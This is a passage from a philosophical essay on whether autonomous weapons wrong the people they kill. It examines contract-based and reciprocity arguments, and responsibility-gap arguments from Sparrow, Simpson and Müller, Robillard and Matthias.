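The model covers only volunteers, so it leaves out many of the people who fight, including the mobilised men on both sides in Ukraine. Skerker and colleagues say that covering conscripts would take a more complex argument, but they don't give one. If conscripts have ceded no rights, then human soldiers also wrong them by shooting them, and sending a robot breaks no contract with them.

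The argument would be stronger if conscripts had ceded the right without enlisting, and the account allows this. The duty to support just institutions doesn't depend on joining the army. Under the model, a civilian whose country's army fights on her behalf already cedes the claim not to die as a side effect of a proportionate enemy attack. But if the contract binds people who never chose to be soldiers, its terms are those that soldiers could reasonably accept, whether or not anyone accepted them. It is then unclear why soldiers would reject autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues defend the existing terms by their benefits to soldiers on both sides, and many soldiers might prefer to face a machine if it recognised a surrender more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old does.

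Human soldiers who never weigh moral reasons are a problem for M2. Some shoot out of habit or hatred and give the victim's life no more thought than a drone would. The paper answers that the permission depends on having the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier uses it. This keeps most bad soldiers within the contract. It also avoids a weakness in the older objection that machines can't act for the right reasons, which two of the paper's three authors had made themselves. Machines can't act for the wrong reasons either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, that objection would be a reason to replace them with machines.

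Skerker and colleagues accept that an army would wrong the enemy soldiers it attacked if it deployed people who lack the capacity altogether, such as children or sociopaths who enjoy killing. This is plausible for an army of sociopaths but less so for a single sociopath. Two gunners in the same battery might fire identical shells at a trench on the same order, when one of them, unknown to anyone, is incapable of caring about other people's lives. On this account, the men killed by his shell suffer a wrong that the men killed by the other shell don't. One could reply that the battery commander has the capacity and does the targeting, while the gunners only carry it out. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon could likewise say that the weapon only carries out the officer's targeting.

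### Whether fluency is understanding

M3 may look weaker now that AI models discuss moral reasons fluently. A current model will usually give a competent answer, with objections and hard cases, when asked why a soldier must not shoot a prisoner. Skerker and colleagues wrote that a machine can't distinguish moral rules from the rules of a game, of small-boat navigation or of matching shirts and ties, as any mentally normal adult can. If distinguishing them means sorting examples and explaining the difference, current models can do it.

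However, M3 doesn't depend on machines being bad at this. Skerker and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a future weapon might act just as a morally responsible person would, but they deny that it could appreciate why the rules matter. On their view, people learn what a life is worth from living their own. People know that they will die, choose some projects over others, work at them and are hurt when the projects fail, so they can see that other people's lives matter to those people in the same way. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could feel anything at all. They consider it worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

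Fluent discussion is weak evidence against this. Language models learn from text by people who fear death and care about their projects, so a model would probably write well about mortality even if nothing mattered to it. The writing may also have no connection to the attack. A weapon could carry a language model that produced a thoughtful paragraph about mercy while separate image-recognition software picked the target. On the paper's definition, a duty-bearer forms intentions in response to reasons, so the fluency would count towards understanding only if the reasons in the paragraph at least affected what the weapon did.

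A better challenge to the premise is to ask why felt appreciation should be necessary. Suppose a weapon reliably held its fire whenever there was a good moral reason to do so, even in situations its designers had not foreseen. Its targets would get all the restraint a conscientious soldier would show them. Skerker and colleagues reply that if a person and a machine each judge the same number of civilian deaths acceptable and attack, they don't perform the same action, because only the person can feel the weight of it. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the people killed had a right to an attacker who could feel that weight. So M3 is probably true of today's machines, but the requirement in M2 for felt appreciation still needs a defence.

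### If the weapon is only a tool

The main objection concerns M5. When a soldier fires a rifle, the soldier targets the enemy, and nobody asks whether the rifle has permission to kill. If an autonomous weapon is likewise a means by which an officer attacks, the officer has transferred nothing to it. The officer is a human combatant who can weigh moral reasons, and enemy soldiers have ceded their right to such combatants. The killing would then be within the permission even if M1 to M4 were all true.

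Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, regards autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions their human programmers have made. Riesen, in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that the weapons' hardware and software extend human agency. On this view, people decide in advance what counts as a surrender, or how much harm to civilians is acceptable in a given setting, and tests are needed to determine whether a machine can apply those judgments reliably.

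Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, goes further and argues that the usual picture of these weapons is incoherent. Critics describe a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Robillard thinks the weapon must be either an agent in the morally relevant sense or a "socially-constructed institution" in physical form, a set of decision procedures that people have built into a machine. In a summary of the paper, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he adds that it makes no moral difference whether such procedures are carried out by software or by an office building full of workers.

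If the weapon is an institution, the people who built and used it are responsible for what they knew or should have known, and for what they could have done differently. A harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident. If the weapon is an agent, the weapon itself is responsible. But it may also have rights, so reprogramming it, switching it off or making it fight our wars could be seriously wrong. Robillard also thinks the usual view is dangerous, because designers and officers who see the machine's choices as separate from their own have less reason to examine what they did.

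Robillard is writing about responsibility, but the same choice applies to the contract argument. If the weapon is an institution, human beings hold and use the permission. If it is an agent with a full moral understanding, enemy soldiers can cede their right to that agent as they would to anyone else. M6 fails in both cases.

Skerker and colleagues grant the objection for unsophisticated weapons, which is a large concession because it seems to cover the Phalanx gun and the drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Their argument is about future machines that follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. A critic might say such a machine would have to be a moral agent, since weighing civilian deaths seems to require knowing what a life is worth. Skerker and colleagues answer by dividing soldiers' mistakes into three kinds. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical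 mistake. A soldier who sees the facts correctly but hits a bystander because of fatigue makes a practical mistake. A soldier who has all the facts and still weighs them wrongly makes a moral mistake. A machine could outperform people overall by making far fewer empirical and practical mistakes, even if it lacked some of the capacities that moral agency requires.

This shows that a machine could obey the rules without being a moral agent, but it doesn't show that the machine is more than a tool. A good rifle scope also reduces empirical and practical mistakes, but the soldier who looks through it still does the shooting. M5 holds only if the machine has what the paper calls an intermediate kind of agency. The machine must be independent enough that the officer no longer counts as targeting anyone, yet understand too little to hold a permission itself. Robillard dismisses this as a "weird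 moral chimera".

He seems to reach his conclusion too quickly. A dog that its handler sends into a crowded building chooses whom to bite, but nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible. So something can make choices of a kind without being a moral agent. We would still say that the handler attacked the victim with the dog. Skerker and colleagues believe that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. If they are right, a simpler explanation is that dogs can't tell when someone is surrendering, which a sophisticated machine might be able to do.

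They also reply to Robillard that they don't need to settle the complicated question of whether machine learning could produce decisions that are really the machine's own, because soldiers have no contract with weapon designers. If soldiers did have such a contract, an enemy threatened by an aircraft could permissibly kill a retired engineer who had helped to design it 30 years before. Soldiers instead have a contract with "the agents who decide to use those weapon systems". This is a good reason not to trace the permission back to the designers. But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon is an agent who decides to use it, so they seem to concede the point that the tool objection depends on.

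The accountant example has a similar weakness. An accountant may not send her client's papers to another firm, but she may run them through tax software, and nobody thinks the client has given up her privacy to the software. Skerker and colleagues have to show that an autonomous weapon is more like the other firm than the tax software.

They could still say that the contract, as soldiers now understand it, excludes autonomous weapons, much as it excludes poison gas. Sparrow falls back on convention in this way when he considers whether the weapon is only a means. But there is little evidence that soldiers understand the contract this way. One of the three has spent a career working with the US military and reports that its members overwhelmingly accept the moral equality of combatants, but that doesn't show what they think about robots. According to another of the paper's footnotes, one author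 is no more averse to death by robot than to death by terrorist. And if the exclusion is a convention, states could agree to change it.

The tool objection is weaker when the officer has little idea whom the weapon will attack. An officer who sends a weapon against one trench for ten minutes has decided to attack the soldiers in that trench. If he releases it over a whole province for a month and it kills a cook in the third week, it is hard to say that he targeted the cook. So M5 may be true of some uses, but the reason is that the officer has limited the attack so loosely. A large minefield raises the same doubt, though it involves no artificial agent.

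This also affects the comparison with older long-range weapons. Skerker and colleagues distinguish these from autonomous weapons by who picks the target. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he makes the targeting decision and can grapple with what he has done. The crew of a piloted drone can do so too. The distinction would be clear if M5 were true of every autonomous weapon, but an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against a particular trench has also decided whom to attack and can also be troubled by that decision.

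### Arguments from shared risk

Another group of arguments bases the permission to kill on shared danger, so it matters whether the attacker could be killed in return. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, Paul Kahn (2002) argued that American military policy increasingly aimed at wars without risk to American forces, and that this strained the traditional justification of combat. He held that once only one side is in danger, war has to become a kind of policing, with different rules about when soldiers may shoot and different bodies overseeing the choice to use force. Simpson (2015) explains the reasoning with an "Underdog" that poses no threat to a "Superpower". The Superpower's soldiers can't give the usual justification for killing the Underdog's soldiers, so they have to treat them roughly as police would. This would be a major restriction, because police may shoot a gunman who is about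 to kill someone but may not shoot members of his gang in their sleep.

Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, gives figures that show how one-sided American warfare has become. The United States lost nobody in combat in its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Forty American soldiers died in Afghanistan between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, only eight of them in combat, while the Taliban government fell. Kaempf accepts that armies have hardly ever been evenly matched and that every army tries to gain an advantage. He claims only that the rules of war assume a rough symmetry between the two sides as a whole, and that American warfare has begun to lose that symmetry.

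It is hard to see why the attacker's own danger should matter so much. Someone who can stop a murderer by shooting from a safe window doesn't have to go down to the street first. McMahan points out in his foreword to *Killing by Remote Control* that Kahn's argument threatens the justification for killing even when the killers' cause is just. He contrasts it with a more modest view he finds in Walzer, that soldiers must accept some risk to avoid harming civilians. That view gives no reason to reject remote weapons as such. Neil Renic's *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) makes an argument like Kahn's about wars fought only with drones, and The Strategy Bridge's review of the book criticizes Renic for conflating asymmetry with wrongness. Kahn's argument is most persuasive when the enemy soldiers can't hurt anyone, but then the objection to killing them is that they are harmless, and it would still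 apply if an accident or a storm put the attacker in some danger.

Kahn's argument doesn't apply only to autonomous weapons. The pilots over Kosovo flew their own aircraft, and a drone pilot in Nevada is about as safe as an officer who launches an autonomous drone. Autonomous weapons also don't make a war riskless for the army that uses them. In Ukraine, where each side hunts the other's drone crews, a crew that launches an autonomous weapon is still in danger. Kahn's test would therefore rule out the bombing over Kosovo but not that launch.

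Hall, in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, combines the appeal to risk with the idea of a contract. Soldiers gain the right to kill each other by giving up the right not to be killed, and Hall argues that a soldier can't meaningfully make this exchange with a drone, because a drone can't be killed and so has nothing to give up. An early reviewer objected that weapons have no right to life and that nobody needs to explain a weapon's right to kill. Hall replies that drones are not mere weapons, because they move around the battlefield and carry weapons of their own. But he is writing about the Predator and the Reaper, which human crews fly by remote control. Those crews can be killed, at least in principle, and they choose the targets. His argument treats piloted and autonomous drones alike, which is consistent with the treaty he wants against all armed drones, but it can't support a ban on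 autonomous drones alone.

Bradley Strawser thinks the risk to soldiers is a reason to use remote weapons. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), he sees drones as the latest step in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies for their own protection. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that a state fighting a just war should not needlessly expose its soldiers to lethal danger. If a drone can replace a crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability, the state must use the drone. Strawser makes an exception for autonomous weapons because he finds the principled objections to them strong enough to override this duty.

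Riesen wants to remove the exception. Drone pilots in Nevada already face very little lethal risk, so Riesen extends the principle to psychological harm and to the risk of being to blame for a wrongful death. Suppose either one commander or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers could decide on a strike that would kill three important terrorists and three civilians. Either would wrongly approve it. Riesen prefers the panel, because blame is like pain, and one person suffering a hundred units is worse than a hundred people suffering one each. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame for mistakes among officers, companies and governments. Riesen applies this only to weapons that, on average, follow the laws of war as well as piloted drones do.

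Skerker and colleagues think a capacity to suffer over killing is part of what qualifies a person to hold the permission, while Riesen treats that suffering as a harm from which the state should protect its soldiers. These views are partly compatible, because an officer can have the capacity without suffering often. But guilt can also restrain people. Riesen admits that drone pilots who share the blame might kill unjustly more often, and answers that sharing blame can't change how a machine behaves. However, sharing blame could still change how readily people launch the machine.

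Strawser's principle favours whatever keeps soldiers safest, so the limit he sets on autonomous weapons must rest on the other objections he accepts. Where drone pilots are prime targets, as in Ukraine, even the original principle gives an army fighting a just war some reason to use weapons that need no pilot.

### Reciprocity without risk

Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, argues that these weapons should be banned however much AI improves. Brand draws on Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. On this account, a moral duty binds everyone, whatever their role. A civilian can demand that a soldier not target her, but she must accept that the soldier could make the same demand if they changed places. Brand infers that the two parties to a duty must be the same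 kind of being, or the exchange of roles would make no sense. Machines don't face death as people do, so they can never be party to the duties of *jus in bello*, however well they imitate human abilities.

The "never" depends on the claim that no machine could be concerned with its own mortality, which is plausible now but is also a claim about future machines. Brand considers an objection from Jenkins and Purves that a ban on these grounds would extend to cruise missiles and long-range artillery, and that a return to close combat would make war deadlier. He replies by citing a Canadian-led UN study that attributes the fall in war deaths to small-scale fighting and better healthcare rather than to long-range weapons. That reply addresses whether a wider ban would make war deadlier, but it doesn't explain why the argument wouldn't also rule out cruise missiles.

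An argument from reciprocity could allow cruise missiles, because the officer who fires one is human and could change places with the people it is about to hit. But the same reasoning would allow autonomous weapons, since a human officer launches those too.

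## Does every death in war need someone to answer for it?

Strand B could succeed even if strand A fails, because it doesn't depend on who holds the permission to kill in war. It starts from B1, the premise that killing in war is just only if some person can fairly answer for it. The best-known source is Walzer, who calls the assignment of responsibility "the critical test of the argument for justice". He reasons that if people in war mostly act freely, some of their choices are moral ones, and others must be able to praise or blame them for those choices. He also argues that there can't be war crimes without war criminals, and concludes that there can be no justice in war without "responsible men and women".

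Königs (2022) remarks in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that Walzer offers little support for this conclusion. The criticism is partly fair. A crime is a wrong that somebody commits, so it is almost true by definition that every crime has a criminal. But that reasoning does not cover deaths that are not crimes, and wars cause many of those.

Walzer denies, however, that we can name a guilty person for every violation of human rights in wartime, because fear, coercion, ignorance and even madness can excuse people. In his view, a theory of justice should identify the people we may ask for an account by their "offices and circumstances". We learn their names, if at all, by working through cases.

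One of Walzer's cases is Ernst von Weizsäcker, the second most senior official in the German Foreign Ministry from 1938 to 1943. A court at Nuremberg convicted him of crimes against peace, but a review reversed the conviction because he had opposed Hitler's aggression from inside the ministry. He still received seven years in prison because, when the SS asked for the ministry's opinion on its policy towards the Jews, he knew what the policy was and raised no objection. Walzer thinks moral standards are stricter than the court's and that Weizsäcker should have resigned. He was guilty because of the post he held and what he knew while he held it, whether or not he had killed anyone himself.

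Walzer similarly holds that ordinary soldiers are not to blame for the war itself. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* explains that he excuses them because their state deceives and compels them and they can't be sure whether its cause is just. The leaders who started the war must answer for everyone who dies in it. So when an invading conscript shoots a defender, the person who answers for the death may be a minister who has never heard of either man. That minister would be just as responsible if the invaders had sent a machine instead of the conscript.

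### Sparrow's condition on weapons

Sparrow goes further. He holds that an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the enemies it kills, and above all for the civilians. It is therefore wrong, he argues, to use a weapon whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. He says this condition can be seen either as one more rule of *jus in bello* or as a precondition for applying those rules at all.

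Sparrow gives four reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war. The first is respect for the enemy, because we treat people "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them. The second is that relatives have a claim to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. The third is that the rules of war must apply to somebody. The rule of distinction, for example, assumes that we can say who is responsible for an attack that may break it. The fourth is deterrence, which would fail if courts had nobody to prosecute.

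These grounds don't all support the same requirement. Under a strong requirement, some person must be able to answer for each killing. Under a weak one, it is enough that some person can answer for the policy behind it, including the decisions to build the weapon, test it and allow its use in a certain kind of place. Schieman draws a similar distinction in a preprint on autonomous weapons. People who released lethal robots would obviously bear some responsibility for what the robots did, but Schieman treats responsibility for the soldier's share of the killing as a separate matter.

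Deterrence needs only the weak requirement. A general who expects to be jailed for fielding a weapon that bombs prisoners has a reason to test it first, whether or not anyone answers for each bomb. Königs argues that responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody has been careless or malicious. An engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is to blame for the injuries it causes, even if she couldn't predict where it would go. Careless people would therefore still face blame, punishment and claims for compensation.

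Champagne (2025) objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that nobody can foresee or limit what a truly autonomous machine does, so it makes no sense to call its makers careless once it has been released. But he says people can refuse to release such a machine, or can publicly accept the consequences before they do. The threat of sanctions can affect these decisions.

The claim that rules must apply to somebody doesn't require someone to answer for each killing either. Königs points out that an attack can satisfy distinction, proportionality and necessity even if nobody is responsible for it. An attack on civilians breaks the rule of distinction because of whom it targets, and finding a culprit afterwards wouldn't change that. This is right about outcomes, but rules are also supposed to guide people. A landslide that misses a village hasn't obeyed the rule of distinction,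 because there was nobody for the rule to guide. With an autonomous weapon, the rule can guide the people who program and launch it.

Respect and the relatives' claim are more promising grounds for the strong requirement, because they concern the particular person who died. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* notes that the Hebrew Bible demands a reckoning for bloodshed, using a verb that means to inquire or seek with care. But a careful inquiry can end without finding a culprit. Suppose a mother learns that her son died because a weapon with a known error rate misidentified his shovel as a rifle. She can find out who accepted that error rate and why. She may still feel that nobody has told her why it had to be him. But a mother whose son died in an artillery barrage often has the same complaint, since the gunners didn't pick him out.

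Königs thinks an army could show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute of silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message. This doesn't fully answer Sparrow. An army could build a monument to people it had killed without a thought, and if we owe it to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for their deaths, fulfilling that duty is more than sending a message. Königs's stronger point is that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Sparrow accepted this in his 2016 paper and conceded that the foundations of the case against these weapons are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he still thought them strong enough to support a ban.

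### Landmines

Sparrow suggests that landmines already fail his condition. People usually object to anti-personnel mines because a mine can't tell a soldier from a civilian. He also objects that nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who dies. It is an accident that one farmer steps on the mine and her neighbour doesn't, and an army that lays mines implies that this doesn't matter.

A footnote in the same paper makes the comparison less useful for Sparrow's argument. He admits that we don't usually think about weapons of mass destruction in this way. We hold whoever used the weapon responsible for all the deaths, because that person should have expected to kill non-combatants and no one else could plausibly be responsible. The same seems true of mines. Sparrow replies that both reasons may fail to apply to an autonomous weapon. But an officer who knows the weapon's error rate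 expects some wrongful deaths, and Sparrow denies that the machine could be responsible instead.

In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), a reply to two critics, Sparrow mentions that armies can use mines to defend a fixed installation, in marked areas fenced to keep civilians out. He uses the example to warn against claiming that a weapon can never be used lawfully, but it also tests his condition on responsibility. Suppose an enemy soldier climbs the fence at night and a mine kills him. Nobody decided to kill him in particular, but the officer who ordered the minefield can tell the soldier's family why he died, and it is hard to see what that answer lacks.

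An officer who has mines scattered over farmland is just as easy to identify. The two minefields differ in the danger they pose to civilians, which explains why the second is so much worse. So landmines give little support to the strong requirement, at least if it means that someone must have chosen each victim.

### Accidents, flawless machines and lawful killings

Armies have always caused some deaths for which nobody is to blame. A shell with a hidden flaw falls short, or a soldier fires at a doorway that someone has been shooting from and hits a child who has just run into it. If B1 covered every death, no army could fight justly. Sparrow replies that he rules out only weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

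That reply makes Sparrow's condition depend on how often the gap occurs. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers on one mission in a thousand and attacks armed fighters, its intended targets, on the other 999. If the officer who sent it can answer for those 999 missions, the gap is not typical. To call it typical, Sparrow would have to say that the officer can't answer for them either, because the machine chose the targets. That is hard to believe when the attacks went exactly as the officer intended.

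Marta Bo, replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, with or without AI. If she is right, states could do more to make people answer for mistakes, and a new weapon would not be acceptable just because it left no more deaths without someone to answer for them than soldiers do now. But that would also be a reason to demand more of soldiers and their commanders.

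The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas compares the use of AI to shooting an arrow into a war zone. If the archer took all reasonable precautions, she isn't responsible when the arrow kills someone. Champagne answers that an arrow can only malfunction, whereas an autonomous machine can kill the wrong person while working as designed. He compares such a machine to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cowboys, and asks whether we would give the police guns whose bullets could choose their own direction. We would not, but Champagne is talking about machines with something like free will, and he says only these produce responsibility gaps, so a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is much closer to the arrow.

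Champagne also argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, much as a calamity is, so nobody can accept that such gaps exist and be indifferent to them. Even if he is right, this doesn't show how serious the problem is. His minimum claim is that it is a problem in the way the mind-body problem is, but Sparrow's argument requires a problem serious enough to make using the weapon wrong.

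A weapon that never made a mistake would attack only people whom the rules allow it to attack, recognise every surrender and never do disproportionate harm to civilians. There would be no war crimes for anyone to answer for, so it wouldn't seem to matter that the courts had nobody to punish. If B1 is about blame for wrongful deaths, it is an objection to unreliable machines and gets weaker as they improve.

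No army has such a weapon, but the example is a fair test of the principle, and the aircraft in Sparrow's own argument is imaginary too. His better reply is that if respect for enemies requires a responsible person at all, it requires one for every enemy an army kills, including those it kills lawfully. But the officer who launches a flawless weapon could easily be that person. She would know in advance that it would kill only legitimate targets and people whose deaths were a proportionate side effect, so it would be fair to ask her to answer for the deaths.

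Lawful killings also show that "responsible" in B1 can't mean "to blame". Nobody is to blame when one soldier lawfully shoots another, so a condition that required a culprit would forbid the most ordinary killing in war. B1 has to mean that someone is answerable for the killing. A rifleman can answer for it by saying that the man he shot was advancing on his position. This reading saves B1 from the objection, but it also makes the condition easier to meet when an autonomous weapon is used. An officer can answer for the killing by saying that she sent the weapon against the soldiers holding a certain ridge, and that they were firing on her troops.

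### Simpson and Müller on fair risk

Defenders of autonomous weapons usually argue that the weapons would save lives overall. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, avoid this argument because just war theory doesn't let an army wrong some people merely because others would gain more. Sparrow shares this assumption, but Simpson and Müller judge the weapons by whether they redistribute risk fairly, which doesn't require someone to blame for each death.

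They start with ordinary engineering. An engineer must build a bridge to a certain standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. It might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer and probably the inspector are responsible. But if it collapses after the kind of heavy rain that comes once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have used up resources that people needed more elsewhere.

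We can't judge some products by a single failure. Suppose the standard for the malaria drug mefloquine is that it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If a patient called Andy has hallucinations, we can't tell whether the drug meets this standard until we know what happened to many other patients. If the drug meets the standard, the company that sells it is responsible for Andy's hallucinations and may owe him compensation. But the company isn't to blame, because the drug is worth having despite the risk.

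Simpson and Müller divide the duties for autonomous weapons in the same way. Governments set the reliability standard, engineers build to it, and commanders use the weapons only in the conditions they are licensed for. Anyone who neglects these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. But if the standard allows a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, some civilians will die even when everyone does their job, and nobody will be to blame for those deaths.

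These civilians had a right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller therefore use the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one infringes the one worker's right, but doesn't violate it if turning the trolley is permissible. They hold that a death in war is unjust only if it violates the victim's right.

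Simpson and Müller therefore need to show that an error rate above zero can be permissible. The objection is that enemy civilians never agreed to the risk and apparently gain nothing from it, while the army that sends robots keeps its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* in the early days of the motor car, when only Toads drive and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. Someone, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car kills a pedestrian there.

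The philosopher James Lenman gives a more precise version of the worry. He argues that people who impose risks must aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected, and that reducing the total harm is not enough. The policies below apply to 20 million people. Lenman contrasts E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
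| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had acted. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G if it were available.

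Critics see autonomous weapons as a case of F, in which the army protects its soldiers by endangering enemy civilians. Simpson and Müller see them as a case of G, because they compare the civilians' risk with what it would be if human soldiers fought the same war, not with the risk in peacetime. If robots are less dangerous to the civilians than those soldiers would be, the civilians gain too, though less than the soldiers who stay at home. Their analogy is a dam built above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off as long as their overall risk of drowning falls. H isn't available in war, because sending robots removes the risk to one side's soldiers but not to the other side's civilians.

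The weapons must therefore put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller reject the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. They expected some weapons to meet both conditions, especially in the air, under water and in space, where there are few civilians. They thought weapons that attack only tanks and artillery might meet them too, because those targets have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. They favor regulating the weapons over banning them, but they don't claim that meeting the conditions is enough to make a weapon permissible, since it might still make governments too ready to go to war.

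### What Sparrow's side can answer

The comparison with bridges and drugs covers malfunctions, but the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers was not malfunctioning. For such machines, Simpson and Müller take up Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is responsible for the killings by the children his forces abducted and armed, however much the children decided for themselves. Simpson and Müller say that those who deploy nearly autonomous robots are likewise responsible for the robots' unjust killings.

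But Kony had already done wrong when he armed the children. An officer who deploys a licensed and well-tested weapon has not obviously done anything wrong, so Kony's guilt doesn't show that she is to blame. Simpson and Müller could say that it is always negligent to give weapons to a machine that independent, just as it is to give them to a child. Someone would then be to blame, but this would also be a good argument for banning such machines.

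Simpson and Müller's conditions also leave out soldiers who have surrendered. The conditions measure the risk to non-combatants, on the assumption that combatants have no complaint about being killed, but the men in the column did have one. Simpson and Müller allow readers to substitute their own account of who may be attacked, so the conditions could also require the risk to surrendering or wounded soldiers to fall. That might be hard to achieve with a weapon that recognised uniforms well but often failed to recognise raised hands.

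A low average risk can also hide a high risk to a few people. The paper gives the example of a weapon that patrols areas held by Islamic State and attacks pickup trucks with heavy machine guns on the back. Such a weapon might make a district safer on average but more dangerous for farmers who carry irrigation pipes in their pickups, because it could mistake the pipes for guns. A soldier at a checkpoint would recognise them at once. For the farmers this would be policy F. Simpson and Müller's own principle, that each person's safety counts, would then forbid the weapon. Regulators would therefore have to check its error rates for groups like these as well as its overall rate.

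Who sets the acceptable rate also matters. The council that builds the dam answers to the villagers below it, who can complain or vote it out, but a government that licenses a weapon doesn't answer in this way to the foreign civilians the weapon may kill. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but they leave well-governed states to license their own weapons. Sparrow's side can fairly insist that somebody be obliged to explain the risk to the enemy's civilians. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* describes a familiar model for this, in which companies and managers can be liable for accidents at work if they didn't take reasonable steps to ensure that people followed the safety rules.

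All of these replies require someone to answer for a policy, and so does Simpson and Müller's argument. An error rate can't be fair to civilians unless someone sets it, checks it and would be to blame for ignoring it. Their argument therefore counts against the strong requirement but relies on the weak one. If B1 states only the weak requirement, strand B rules out autonomous weapons only if nobody can fairly be held to answer even for the decision to use them.

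Anyone who defends the strong requirement has to explain how it applies to older weapons. A gunner who shells a trench may never see the men in it and doesn't choose any of them individually, but most people would say he can answer for each of their deaths. It is not obvious why an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench could not also answer for each death.

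## Can anyone answer for what an autonomous weapon does?

Strand B also depends on the claim, in steps B2 to B6, that nobody can fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Andreas Matthias made an earlier version of this claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), mostly about civilian machines such as elevators, toy dogs and space vehicles.

Matthias starts with how people normally assign responsibility for a machine. The user is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manufacturer said it would, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this is fair because the responsible party is the one who had control. A manual tells users what the machine will do, so they can decide how to use it. Sometimes nobody has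 enough control to be held responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with each radio signal taking 20 minutes to arrive, we blame nobody and society bears the loss.

Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself. It photographs each stretch of ground, records an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars. Similarly, a robot dog in a home could learn to save its battery by galloping, and run into a child.

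Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction, so every error is hers and she can find it. An expert system works out its own route through a set of rules, but people can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which nobody can read directly, so its makers have to use tests to infer what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, a system can keep learning by trial and error while people use it. Its makers then have to permit errors, because the system improves by making them.

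One reply is that engineers can still predict such machines statistically. Matthias rejects this in a footnote, arguing that even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors. His rejection seems too quick. Another of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer, whose designers preferred false alarms to missed tumours. They can't predict which healthy patients will get a false alarm, but they chose to accept false alarms and can explain why.

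Matthias thought that morality and law would have to deal with the responsibility gap because society could not do without learning machines, but Sparrow thought that armies could.

### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow gives two reasons for not holding the programmer responsible. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes responsibility. And a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

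The first of these reasons only moves responsibility to the commanding officer. Sparrow grants that we treat artillery this way. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible when they do. He thinks the comparison would be close enough if autonomous weapons were merely unpredictable. But armies want these weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably. In his view, they differ from artillery because they choose their targets, so orders influence what they do but don't determine it. The more the machine could have done otherwise, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He admits that this "could" remains mysterious, because free will is too large a subject for his paper. This is a weak point, since his case against blaming the officer depends on what "could" means.

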